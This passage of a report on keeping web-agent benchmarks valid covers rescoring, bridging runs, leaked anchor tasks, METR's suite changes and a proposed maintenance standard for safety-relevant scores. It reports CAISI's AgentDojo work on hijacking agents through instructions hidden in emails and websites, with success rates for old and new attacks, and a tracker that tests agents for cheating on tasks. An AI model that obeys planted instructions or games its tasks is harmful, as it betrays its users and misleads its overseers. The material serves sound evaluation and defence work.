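The answer isn't necessarily eight points, because the tasks changed too. The maintainers still have access to agent A, so they also run it again in July on both versions. These are the numbers of tasks passed:

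| Run | 240 tasks in both versions | 60 tasks only in version 1 | 60 tasks only in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, January | 156 | 24 | |
| Agent A, July | 156 | 18 | 36 |
| Agent B, July | 168 | | 36 |

#### Rescoring on common tasks

The cheapest method is to ignore every task that isn't in both versions and to grade the saved runs with the same checker. If *C* is the number of common tasks, and *a* and *b* are the numbers that agents A and B passed, the difference is

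(*b* − *a*)/*C* = (168 − 156)/240 = 5 points.

This requires results for each task but no new runs. It also assumes that the common tasks were equally hard in January and July. That is doubtful on a live benchmark, even if the tasks' wording never changed, so the maintainers should first check that those tasks still work.

Comparing the agents on the same tasks also reduces the effect of chance. If only one agent passes on a fifth of the common tasks, the standard error of the five-point difference is about 2.9 points, compared with 3.9 points if the agents had taken two unrelated sets of 300 tasks. Five points is still within the 95% margin of error, so the maintainers can't yet be sure that agent B is better.

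The comparison applies only to the tasks that remain. If the maintainers removed all the tasks with calendars because those kept breaking, the comparison no longer shows which agent is better at booking hotels.

#### Bridging runs

A bridging run tests the same agent on the old and new versions at the same time. Agent A's July runs make it possible to split the eight-point difference into three parts:

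- **Drift.** Agent A's score on version 1 fell from 60% in January to 58% in July, a change of −2 points.
- **Version effect.** In July, agent A scored 58% on version 1 and 64% on version 2, a change of +6 points.
- **Difference between the agents.** On version 2 in July, agent A scored 64% and agent B 68%, a difference of +4 points.

The parts add up to eight points, but only four come from a better agent. The four points are less than the five-point gain on the common tasks because the two agents did equally well on the new tasks.

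The method assumes that agent A is unchanged, including its software and settings. Agents also give different results when they repeat a task, so the maintainers should run each version several times.

A new version of a benchmark can be easier for one agent and harder for another, so if one agent scores six points higher on it, other agents may not. Before adjusting other agents' old scores, maintainers should test at least a weak, a middling and a strong agent on both versions, and make the adjustment only if all three scores change by a similar amount.

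#### A statistical model with anchor tasks

If agent A is no longer available, the maintainers can't run it on version 2, but they can estimate how it would have done. Item response theory, which testing organizations use to compare exams from different years, gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty. In its simplest form, the probability *p* that an agent passes a task is given by

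ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty.

An agent has an even chance of passing a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. Adding one to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the formula's predictions, so abilities estimated separately from two versions are on unrelated scales. Anchor tasks, which stay the same in both versions, connect the two scales.

In the example, the 240 common tasks can serve as anchors. For simplicity, suppose they all have a difficulty of 0 and that the 60 new tasks are equally hard as each other. The calculation then has four steps:

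1. Agent A passed 65% of the anchors, so its ability is ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62.
2. Agent B passed 70% of them, so its ability is ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85.
3. Agent B passed 60% of the new tasks. Since ln(0.60/0.40) is 0.41, their difficulty is 0.85 − 0.41, or 0.44.
4. For agent A on the new tasks, ability minus difficulty is 0.62 − 0.44, or 0.18. This corresponds to a success rate of about 54%, or 33 of the 60 tasks.

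Agent A would therefore score about 63% on version 2, close to the 64% it scored in the actual run. In practice, tasks differ in difficulty, and a program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the results of many agents.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a fuller model of this kind to the results of 26 AI models on 228 software tasks. In their model, a task's difficulty depends on how long the task takes people, an effect shared by a family of similar tasks, and an effect particular to the task. Statisticians call this a mixed model because it combines fixed quantities, such as each AI's ability, with random ones, such as the effect of a family. Repeated attempts by one AI at one task tend to have the same result, and the model allows for this too.

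A web benchmark could group tasks by website instead of by task family. A statistical model that ignores this grouping counts 43 tasks on one blocked site as 43 independent pieces of evidence, so its margins of error are too small.

All these models assume that a task's difficulty is the same for every agent, apart from random variation. That is questionable for web agents, since a redesign can defeat an agent that works from screenshots without affecting one that reads code. Maintainers can check the assumption by hiding some known results from the model and seeing how well it predicts them. If the predictions are wrong mostly for one type of agent, they should fit separate models or go back to the common tasks.

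### When the anchors leak

Anchor tasks are especially likely to leak because they stay in use the longest. Suppose agent B has memorized the answers to 12 anchors that it would otherwise have failed. It now passes 180 of the 240 instead of 168, and its score on version 2 rises to 72%. All three methods overstate its lead:

| Method | Agent B's lead without the leak | With the leak |
|---|---|---|
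| Common tasks | 5 points | 10 points |
| Bridging run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Statistical model | 5 points | 10 points |

With the statistical model, a leak that helps one agent can also lower another agent's estimated score. The leak makes agent B seem more able than it is, so the model overestimates the difficulty of the new tasks and lowers its estimate for agent A on version 2 from 63% to 62%.

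Maintainers can detect this by comparing agents' results on the anchors with their results on fresh or secret tasks. Here, agent B beats agent A by ten points on the anchors, and the two tie on the new tasks. With only 60 new tasks, this could be chance, but it is a good reason to read agent B's transcripts.

A comparison by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, shows why such a gap isn't proof of a leak. METR calculated its results with and without the 34 of its 228 software tasks whose instructions and solutions are public. It reports each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Leaving out the public tasks changed this figure by no more than 5% to 10% for most models, but reduced it by 40% for Claude Opus 4.6, from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

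Nearly all of the drop came from a few public tasks in which the model has to optimize something, such as a program's speed. Anthropic said it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks, and the model also does unusually well on other optimization tasks. METR therefore thinks the high scores are probably legitimate. The case still shows how much a few public tasks can affect a result. Maintainers can limit this effect by keeping part of the anchor set secret and spreading it over many websites and task types.

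### How METR's estimates moved

METR's January 2026 change of task suite is one of the best-documented version changes. The tasks involve software rather than websites, but the problems are the same. The suite grew from 170 tasks in version 1.0 to 228 in version 1.1 (METR, 2026). METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring had errors, or models could get credit by exploiting a loophole. It also moved its tests to different software. The table gives some of the old and new time horizons in minutes.

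| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The older models' estimates fell and the newer models' rose, so no single correction could have converted the old figures into the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rules for selecting them. Maintainers of web benchmarks can reduce this problem by setting in advance how many tasks must come from each type of website and level of difficulty.

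By the scheme above, this was a major change, and version 2.0 would have been a better name. More than half of the tasks in the new suite were new or updated, and only 102 of the original 170 were unchanged.

#### Separating the tasks from the software

METR used bridging runs to find out how much the new software contributed. It tested three models with every combination of old and new tasks and old and new software, which gave these time horizons in minutes:

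| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new software made little difference on the new tasks, and METR concludes that it explains a relatively small share of the changes. But on the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. For o3, switching to the new software lowered the time horizon by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. Some of this is chance variation between runs, but one test on the old tasks wouldn't have been enough to predict the effect on the new suite.

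#### Models that could not be tested again

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had version 1.0 figures. Of the rest, some were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the test software, and some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. METR ran two models on the new tasks with the old software before their developers withdrew them.

The missing models limit what METR can conclude about the trend. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the new trend still uses version 1.0 figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Because the two trends share their earliest points, their agreement is weak evidence that changing the suite made no difference. For models released since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days to 131, though the two versions cover somewhat different sets of models.

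This shift is larger than the one found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which allowed for errors in METR's measurements of how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error could change the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Trends may therefore be less sensitive to errors in measuring the tasks than to changes in which tasks are included.

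METR also reports that its new estimates generally lie within the old margins of error. This is weak reassurance, because those margins show how far an estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share many tasks. The estimates should have moved much less than the margins allow.

A large percentage change can represent a small change in results. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. In that range, passing slightly fewer tasks can shorten a model's time horizon a lot, which may partly explain the 57% drop for GPT-4. Maintainers who convert success rates into another unit should publish the success rates too.

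Even a well-linked version can run out of hard tasks. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with version 1.1. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities AI models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. A similar notice would be useful on web benchmarks, to mark the score above which broken tasks and checker errors make it hard to tell agents apart.

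### Correcting published scores

*Emergence WebVoyager*, which replaced WebVoyager's fixed dates with templates, also proposes that maintainers formally remove any task that becomes impossible and update the success rates of all earlier evaluations, so that the leaderboard stays valid and comparable.

If Browser Use, Skyvern and the others had published a result for each WebVoyager task, anyone could recalculate their scores on the tasks they all attempted in the same form. This would apply the common-task method to a whole leaderboard, and it would have prevented much of the confusion over the benchmark.

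But replacing old scores also changes the historical record. Suppose Northfell closes in May. An agent that bought the right tent there in January completed the task fairly, and deleting the task removes that success from its score. A reader who follows a citation to a score of 60% and finds 65% on the leaderboard may think that someone made a mistake. If a company used the 60% to decide whether an agent was safe to release, an auditor needs to see that figure.

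The objection is sound, but it applies only to erasing the old scores. Maintainers can keep each original score as a record of what happened and show a recalculated score beside it for comparisons. For agent A in the example above, the entries might look like this:

| Score | Version | Tasks | Date of runs | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.0.0 | 300 | January | Original result |
| 65% | Tasks shared by 1.0.0 and 2.0.0 | 240 | January | Recalculated without the 60 replaced tasks |
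| 64% | 2.0.0 | 300 | July | Bridging run |

The entries show that agent A didn't improve between January and July. Without them, a reader could mistake the rise from 60% to 65% for progress.

The main result should depend on when the fault began. If the checker was wrong from the start, the corrected score should replace the original. If the site changed after the agent was tested, the original score should remain the main result because it still shows how well the agent did at the time. The recalculated score is then only for comparing the agent with those tested since.

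Errors in the analysis should be treated like errors in the checker. METR found that a term in its statistical method made the fitted curves too shallow. Correcting this on March 3, 2026 lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less, although none of the models' runs had changed. In the three-part scheme, this would be a corrective change, so corrective changes are not necessarily small.

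METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* comes close to the arrangement recommended here. The page offers the version 1.0 and 1.1 results side by side, links to the raw data and lists updates by date. In the March 3 entry, METR says only that it corrected a mistake affecting its measurements, so readers have to find out from a separate post how much the figures changed. They wouldn't need that post if the entry gave the old and new figures, as Anthropic did when it corrected Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores.

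For each change, a web benchmark's public log should give the date, the version, the number of tasks affected, the reason, and the scores before and after, but not the corrected answers. If maintainers can't recalculate an old score because nobody saved the results for each task, they should leave it on the page with its version number and label it as not comparable.

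## A maintenance standard for benchmarks that inform safety decisions

A corrected score matters most when somebody has already acted on the old one. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), safety evaluations inform whether the company releases a model, which safeguards come with it and what the next round of safety training should address. If a test understated a dangerous ability, customers may have used the agent for months without the safeguards it needed, and correcting the score does not undo that.

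### The direction of an error

The same fault in a benchmark can affect two kinds of safety test differently. Some tests measure dangerous abilities, so a high success rate is a warning. Others measure how well an agent resists attacks, so a high rate of successful attacks is a warning.

| Fault | Test of a dangerous ability | Test of resistance to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | The agent fails tasks it could do, which hides the ability | Attacks fail because the test doesn't work, so the agent looks safer |
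| Leaked material | The agent passes with a copied answer, which suggests an ability it may not have | The developer may have trained the agent to resist exactly these attacks, so it looks safer |
| Old material | Strong agents pass nearly everything, so the score no longer shows how far they have come | The agent resists known attacks but perhaps not new ones, so it looks safer |
| Checker misses successes | The ability looks weaker than it is | Successful attacks go uncounted, so the agent looks safer |

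On an attack test, all four faults make the agent look safer than it is, so they can't offset each other the way leaks and broken tasks can on an ability test.

False alarms also deprive users of functions they could have used safely, and a developer who once added safeguards because leaked answers had inflated a score may take the next warning less seriously.

### Attack sets that go out of date

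Researchers at ETH Zurich built AgentDojo to test whether attackers can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in an email, file or website that it reads. The agent comes across these instructions while working on a legitimate task for a user, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task they describe. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, Slack and a bank, so changes to real websites can't break it.

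AgentDojo's attacks still went out of date, as CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* shows. CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in the original scenarios, connecting the benchmark to the common testing framework Inspect, and adding harmful tasks. The new tasks involved running an untrusted program on the user's computer, stealing data in bulk and sending phishing emails. The agent often followed the malicious instructions in all three areas.

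CAISI then developed new attacks with the UK AI Security Institute. The agent ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which resisted the old attacks much better than the previous version did. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest old one.

The agent was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the attacks. The testers developed the new attacks on a random part of the workspace tasks and measured their success on the rest. The attacks also worked in the other three environments, so they probably don't fit only a few tasks. But the testers designed them for this model, so the 81% measures what determined attackers could do to it, not what an average user would face. The model is also two years old, so the figures are weak evidence about today's agents. They do show that an old attack set can be badly misleading,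 since anyone who compared the two versions of the model on the old attacks alone would have seen a large gain in safety and missed most of the remaining risk.

CAISI also found that attacks aimed at five tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would almost never all fail, so some attacks must have failed repeatedly while others worked nearly every time. The average also combines very different harms, because one task was to send a harmless email and another was to steal and delete a user's files. The theft succeeded less often than average but would do far more damage, so safety decisions should be based on the rate for each task.

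Maintainers who add attacks should keep the old ones and run both sets on the same agent, as CAISI did. Without this bridging run, readers can't tell whether a higher attack success rate comes from better attacks or a weaker agent.

### What existing guidance asks for

Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *BetterBench*, drew up 46 criteria for a good benchmark and scored 24 benchmarks on them. On validity, they ask developers to define the ability they test and explain how people should and shouldn't read the score. On maintenance, they ask developers to check regularly that the code still works, give users a way to report problems and name a contact person. They also ask developers to say when they have stopped maintaining a benchmark.

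A web benchmark could do all of this while a tenth of its tasks are broken, because the code can still run after a site stops selling the tent that a task asks for. Reuel and colleagues recommend version numbers but don't score them. They have no criteria for retirement because they can't assess it while a benchmark is still active. That is a fair reason, but the maintainers of an active benchmark can still publish the rule for retiring it.

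Newer official guidance comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31. The draft covers agents as well as language models and is mainly for people who run tests. Its three parts deal with choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. None is devoted to keeping a benchmark valid after release.

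Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, reports that wrong answer keys do particular damage to measures of whether an agent knows when it is likely to fail. If an agent is sure of a correct answer and the key is wrong, the agent looks overconfident. These measures improved for almost every agent when the analysis included only tasks with verified grading. A developer who wants an agent to hand difficult cases to a person could therefore draw the wrong conclusion from a stale key, even if it barely changes the success rate.

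In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It asks outside evaluators to use three-part version numbers, consider whether models have seen the test material, keep full logs and compare judge models with human graders. It also asks them to record any fault they find and decide whether to rerun the affected part. The guidance links to the initial draft of NIST AI 800-2, so the final version had apparently not come out by July.

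These rules are sensible, but the document excludes agent evaluations, attack tests, the building of new benchmarks and the interpretation of results. The network notes that many of the document's practices also apply to agents. Turning off internet access is often an exception, because an agent on a live benchmark needs it. The document also sets no check interval, expiry date or retirement rule.

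### The proposed standard

The nine clauses below are for web-agent benchmarks whose scores inform safety decisions. "Source" marks what comes from existing practice, and "inferred" marks what follows from the evidence on how scores go wrong.

1. **Published protocol.** Before the first test, the maintainers publish the decision that the score will inform, the threshold, the number of runs and their rules for the other eight clauses. They also state what happens if a result is too uncertain to settle the matter. Unless they have a good reason for another choice, the safeguards apply. *Source:* Cochrane's rules for living reviews, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which calls agreeing on methods in advance best practice. *Inferred:* the rule for uncertain results.
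2. **Check interval.** The maintainers check all tasks, stored answers and the checker every three months, and again in the two weeks before a test that informs a decision. They look for new attacks on the same schedule. *Source:* Cochrane, for fixed dates. *Inferred:* the length of the interval.
3. **Update triggers.** The maintainers issue an update within 30 days if known faults could move a score across the threshold, if over 5% of tasks fail a check, or if a new attack clearly beats the strongest old one. They also do so before a judge model goes out of service. *Source:* Cochrane's rule on evidence that could change a conclusion. *Inferred:* the numbers, and the triggers for attacks and judge models.
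4. **Version record.** Every score carries a version number and the dates of its runs. A public log explains each change and gives the scores before and after it. *Source:* the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science for the numbering, and Akl and colleagues for the list of changes. *Inferred:* the log leaves out corrected answers.
5. **Leak audit.** For each test that informs a decision, the maintainers run a closed-book check, review the transcripts and repeat affected tasks with the leak blocked. *Source:* the reviews and re-runs in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card*. *Inferred:* no decision goes ahead without the audit.
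6. **Re-appraisal rule.** After correcting a task, answer or checker, the maintainers rescore or repeat every result that a current decision depends on. They then tell the people who made the decision. *Source:* Cochrane, for judging old and new evidence consistently. *Inferred:* the duty to tell decision makers.
7. **Expiry date.** Each result expires three months after the test, or earlier if a fault or new attack could change the decision. An expired result can't justify removing a safeguard or releasing a new version of the agent. *Inferred:* the whole clause.
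8. **Retirement rule.** The benchmark stops informing decisions if more than a fifth of its tasks are out of service, if it can no longer measure the strongest agents, or if the maintainers miss two checks in a row. They post a notice and name a successor if there is one. *Source:* the stopping rules that Murad and colleagues proposed for living reviews, and Reuel and colleagues for the notice. *Inferred:* the numbers.
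9. **Named maintainer.** One person is responsible for the checks and has a deputy. Both publish their funding and financial interests, and nobody with an agent on the leaderboard decides which tasks count. *Source:* Reuel and colleagues for the contact person. *Inferred:* the deputy and the separation of roles.

The re-appraisal rule covers every result behind a decision because a partial correction can mislead. When Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6, it re-verified only the best-scoring single-agent configuration. That is enough for a headline figure, but if a decision depended on how the score rises with a larger computing budget, correcting only one of the points could distort the trend.

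The treatment of an expired result should also depend on what it showed. If an agent scored above the danger threshold in January and the result has expired by April, its safeguards should stay. Otherwise the developer could remove them just by waiting for the result to expire. If the agent scored below the threshold, the developer needs a new test before relying on that result again.

### Why three months

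An agent's result can go out of date even if its model stays the same. The developer may give the model better tools or more time, and attackers learn from each other. Comparisons with other agents also go out of date as developers release new ones.

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. That is about 3.3 doublings a year, or a tenfold increase. The table compares this growth with the share of tasks that would break at the rate Pan and colleagues found for Mind2Web.

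| Time between updates | Doublings | Growth in time horizon | Tasks broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1% |
| 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8 times | 3% |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 times | 6% |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times | 12% |

Suppose that in January the best agents complete half of the tasks that take a person four hours. At this pace, they would complete half of the 40-hour tasks a year later. By then, a benchmark whose longest tasks take four hours would be of little use for deciding how much further to raise its thresholds.

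The estimate comes from software tasks, and web agents may improve at a different pace. But even if their time horizons took twice as long to double, about 1.7 doublings would pass between yearly updates. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found the doubling times robust, but it did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that could change the doubling time.

Updating every three months is a compromise that keeps growth between updates below one doubling and limits breakage to a few percent on a benchmark that decays like Mind2Web. Some sites will need more frequent checks. A frozen benchmark may need fewer checks for broken tasks, but its difficulty and attacks go out of date as quickly as any other benchmark's.

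### A score near the threshold

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any agent that can complete at least 50% of a benchmark's 200 tasks. An agent passes 88, or 44%, so the safeguards don't seem necessary. Then an audit finds that six of the passes came from leaked answers and that 14 of the failures were on broken tasks. The checker made no other mistakes.

The agent's true score depends on how it would have done on those 20 tasks without the faults.

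| Assumption about the 20 faulty tasks | Passes | Tasks counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would fail them all | 82 | 200 | 41% |
| Leave them out | 82 | 180 | 45.6% |
| It would pass them all | 102 | 200 | 51% |

The highest possible score is above the threshold, so the developer can't yet conclude that the safeguards are unnecessary. The maintainers first have to repair the 14 broken tasks, block the leaks and rerun all 20 tasks. The agent needs to pass at least 18 of them to reach 50%.

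That would be very unlikely if the 20 tasks were typical. At its usual success rate, the agent would pass about nine of them, for a total of 45.5%. But faulty tasks often aren't typical. If a bot check had blocked a site with mostly easy tasks, the agent might pass nearly all of them. Rerunning the 20 tasks takes about a tenth of the effort of the original test, so it is worth doing to remove the doubt.

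The developer also has to allow for chance. If the agent passes nine of the repeated tasks, its score of 45.5% has a 95% margin of error of about seven points, so its success rate on similar tasks could still be above 50%. Under a stricter rule, the developer would waive the safeguards only if the score plus its margin of error were below 50%. On 200 tasks, that means no more than 86 passes, so the agent with 91 would get the safeguards. The developer should choose between the two rules before the test, because once the score is known, choosing a rule also means choosing whether to apply the safeguards.

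If the tasks can't be repaired in time, the developer should apply the safeguards until they are repaired. An agent far from the threshold doesn't need this much care. For example, an agent with 20 passes and 14 failures on broken tasks could score at most 17%, so repairing those tasks wouldn't change the decision.

### Objections to the standard

Many benchmarks come from university groups with no money for regular maintenance. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each of 200 tasks, four checks a year take 200 hours, before any repairs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open what evaluators with few resources should do first.

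Most benchmarks don't inform safety decisions, so they don't need the full standard. For those that inform safety decisions, software can replay many of the tasks, and calculating the highest possible score shows when repairs can wait. CAISI's work on AgentDojo took several days and found a risk that the old attacks had largely failed to reveal. People who base decisions on a score should pay for its upkeep. If nobody will, the expiry date costs almost nothing and at least keeps readers from mistaking the old score for a current one.

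Outsiders can't find errors in secret tasks, and giving an auditor access only partly solves this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

METR kept the right to disclose that redactions took place and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Benchmark auditors should insist on the same terms. Readers then know how much they are taking on trust, though they still can't check it. Alternatively, a public body could hold the test material. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST will test models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text.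 A similar program for web agents would still need somebody to check the live sites.

**Maintainers have an interest in the result.** A developer that maintains its own benchmark may be slow to repair tasks that its agent fails. An independent company that sells protection may prefer alarming results. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are giving outside evaluators a larger role, but many questions remain about the field's independence and the state of its science.

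Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and don't depend on it financially or operationally. This is a good rule for maintainers too, but it leaves open who chooses and pays them. Anthropic selects its own evaluators, and in METR's assessment it also decided what to redact. The standard can't remove such conflicts of interest, but it can make them harder to act on, because the protocol fixes the rules before anyone knows the scores and the log shows when maintainers depart from those rules.

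### Does a running tracker meet the standard?

Gray Swan, a security company, publishes safety results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models. The benchmarks cover misuse, attacks on agents, and agents' own behavior, such as cheating on ordinary tasks. The table compares the tracker's home page with the nine clauses.

| Clause | What the home page shows | Evidence that the clause is met |
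|---|---|---|
| Published protocol | A methodology, but no thresholds for decisions | Partial |
| Check interval | Tests of each new model release, but no dates for checking the tasks | None |
| Update triggers | No stated conditions | None |
| Version record | A benchmark numbered 2.0 and a dated changelog | Strong |
| Leak audit | Private test items, but no audit results | Partial |
| Re-appraisal rule | A link for reporting errors | Partial |
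| Expiry date | A measurement date for each chart, but no expiry date | Partial |
| Retirement rule | No stated conditions | None |
| Named maintainer | The company's name and an independence policy, but no individual | Partial |

The tracker does best where AgentDojo's original attacks fell short, in keeping attacks current. Gray Swan has held 19 public contests to find new attacks since September 2024, so its attacks have much less time to go out of date. In the latest contest, from November 16 to 27, 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 succeeded. The success rate was 2.8% overall and ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant.

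Its headline figures for chemical and biological misuse give the chance that a safeguard fails within one attempt. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the chemical figure is 1.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 25 would succeed at least once about 30% of the time. The real figure could be lower, because some requests may fail however often an attacker repeats them, or higher, because attackers learn from their failures. A developer deciding on safeguards would also need the measured rate for repeated attempts.

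*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the cheating test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Repeating the runs reduces the effect of luck, but 25 scenarios can't cover every way an agent might cheat, and developers will learn what kinds of shortcut the test is designed to detect.

Gray Swan may also have a stake in the results. The December 2 changelog lists a model labeled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so the company appears to publish scores for a system that carries its own name. An outside reviewer for those scores would help, since other people can't check them while the test items are private.

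The tracker opened on December 1, 2026, so it has no maintenance record to judge yet. Its charts already show measurement dates, and Gray Swan could add one line to each giving an expiry date. Under the three-month rule, a result measured on November 17 would need a new test by February 17, 2027.
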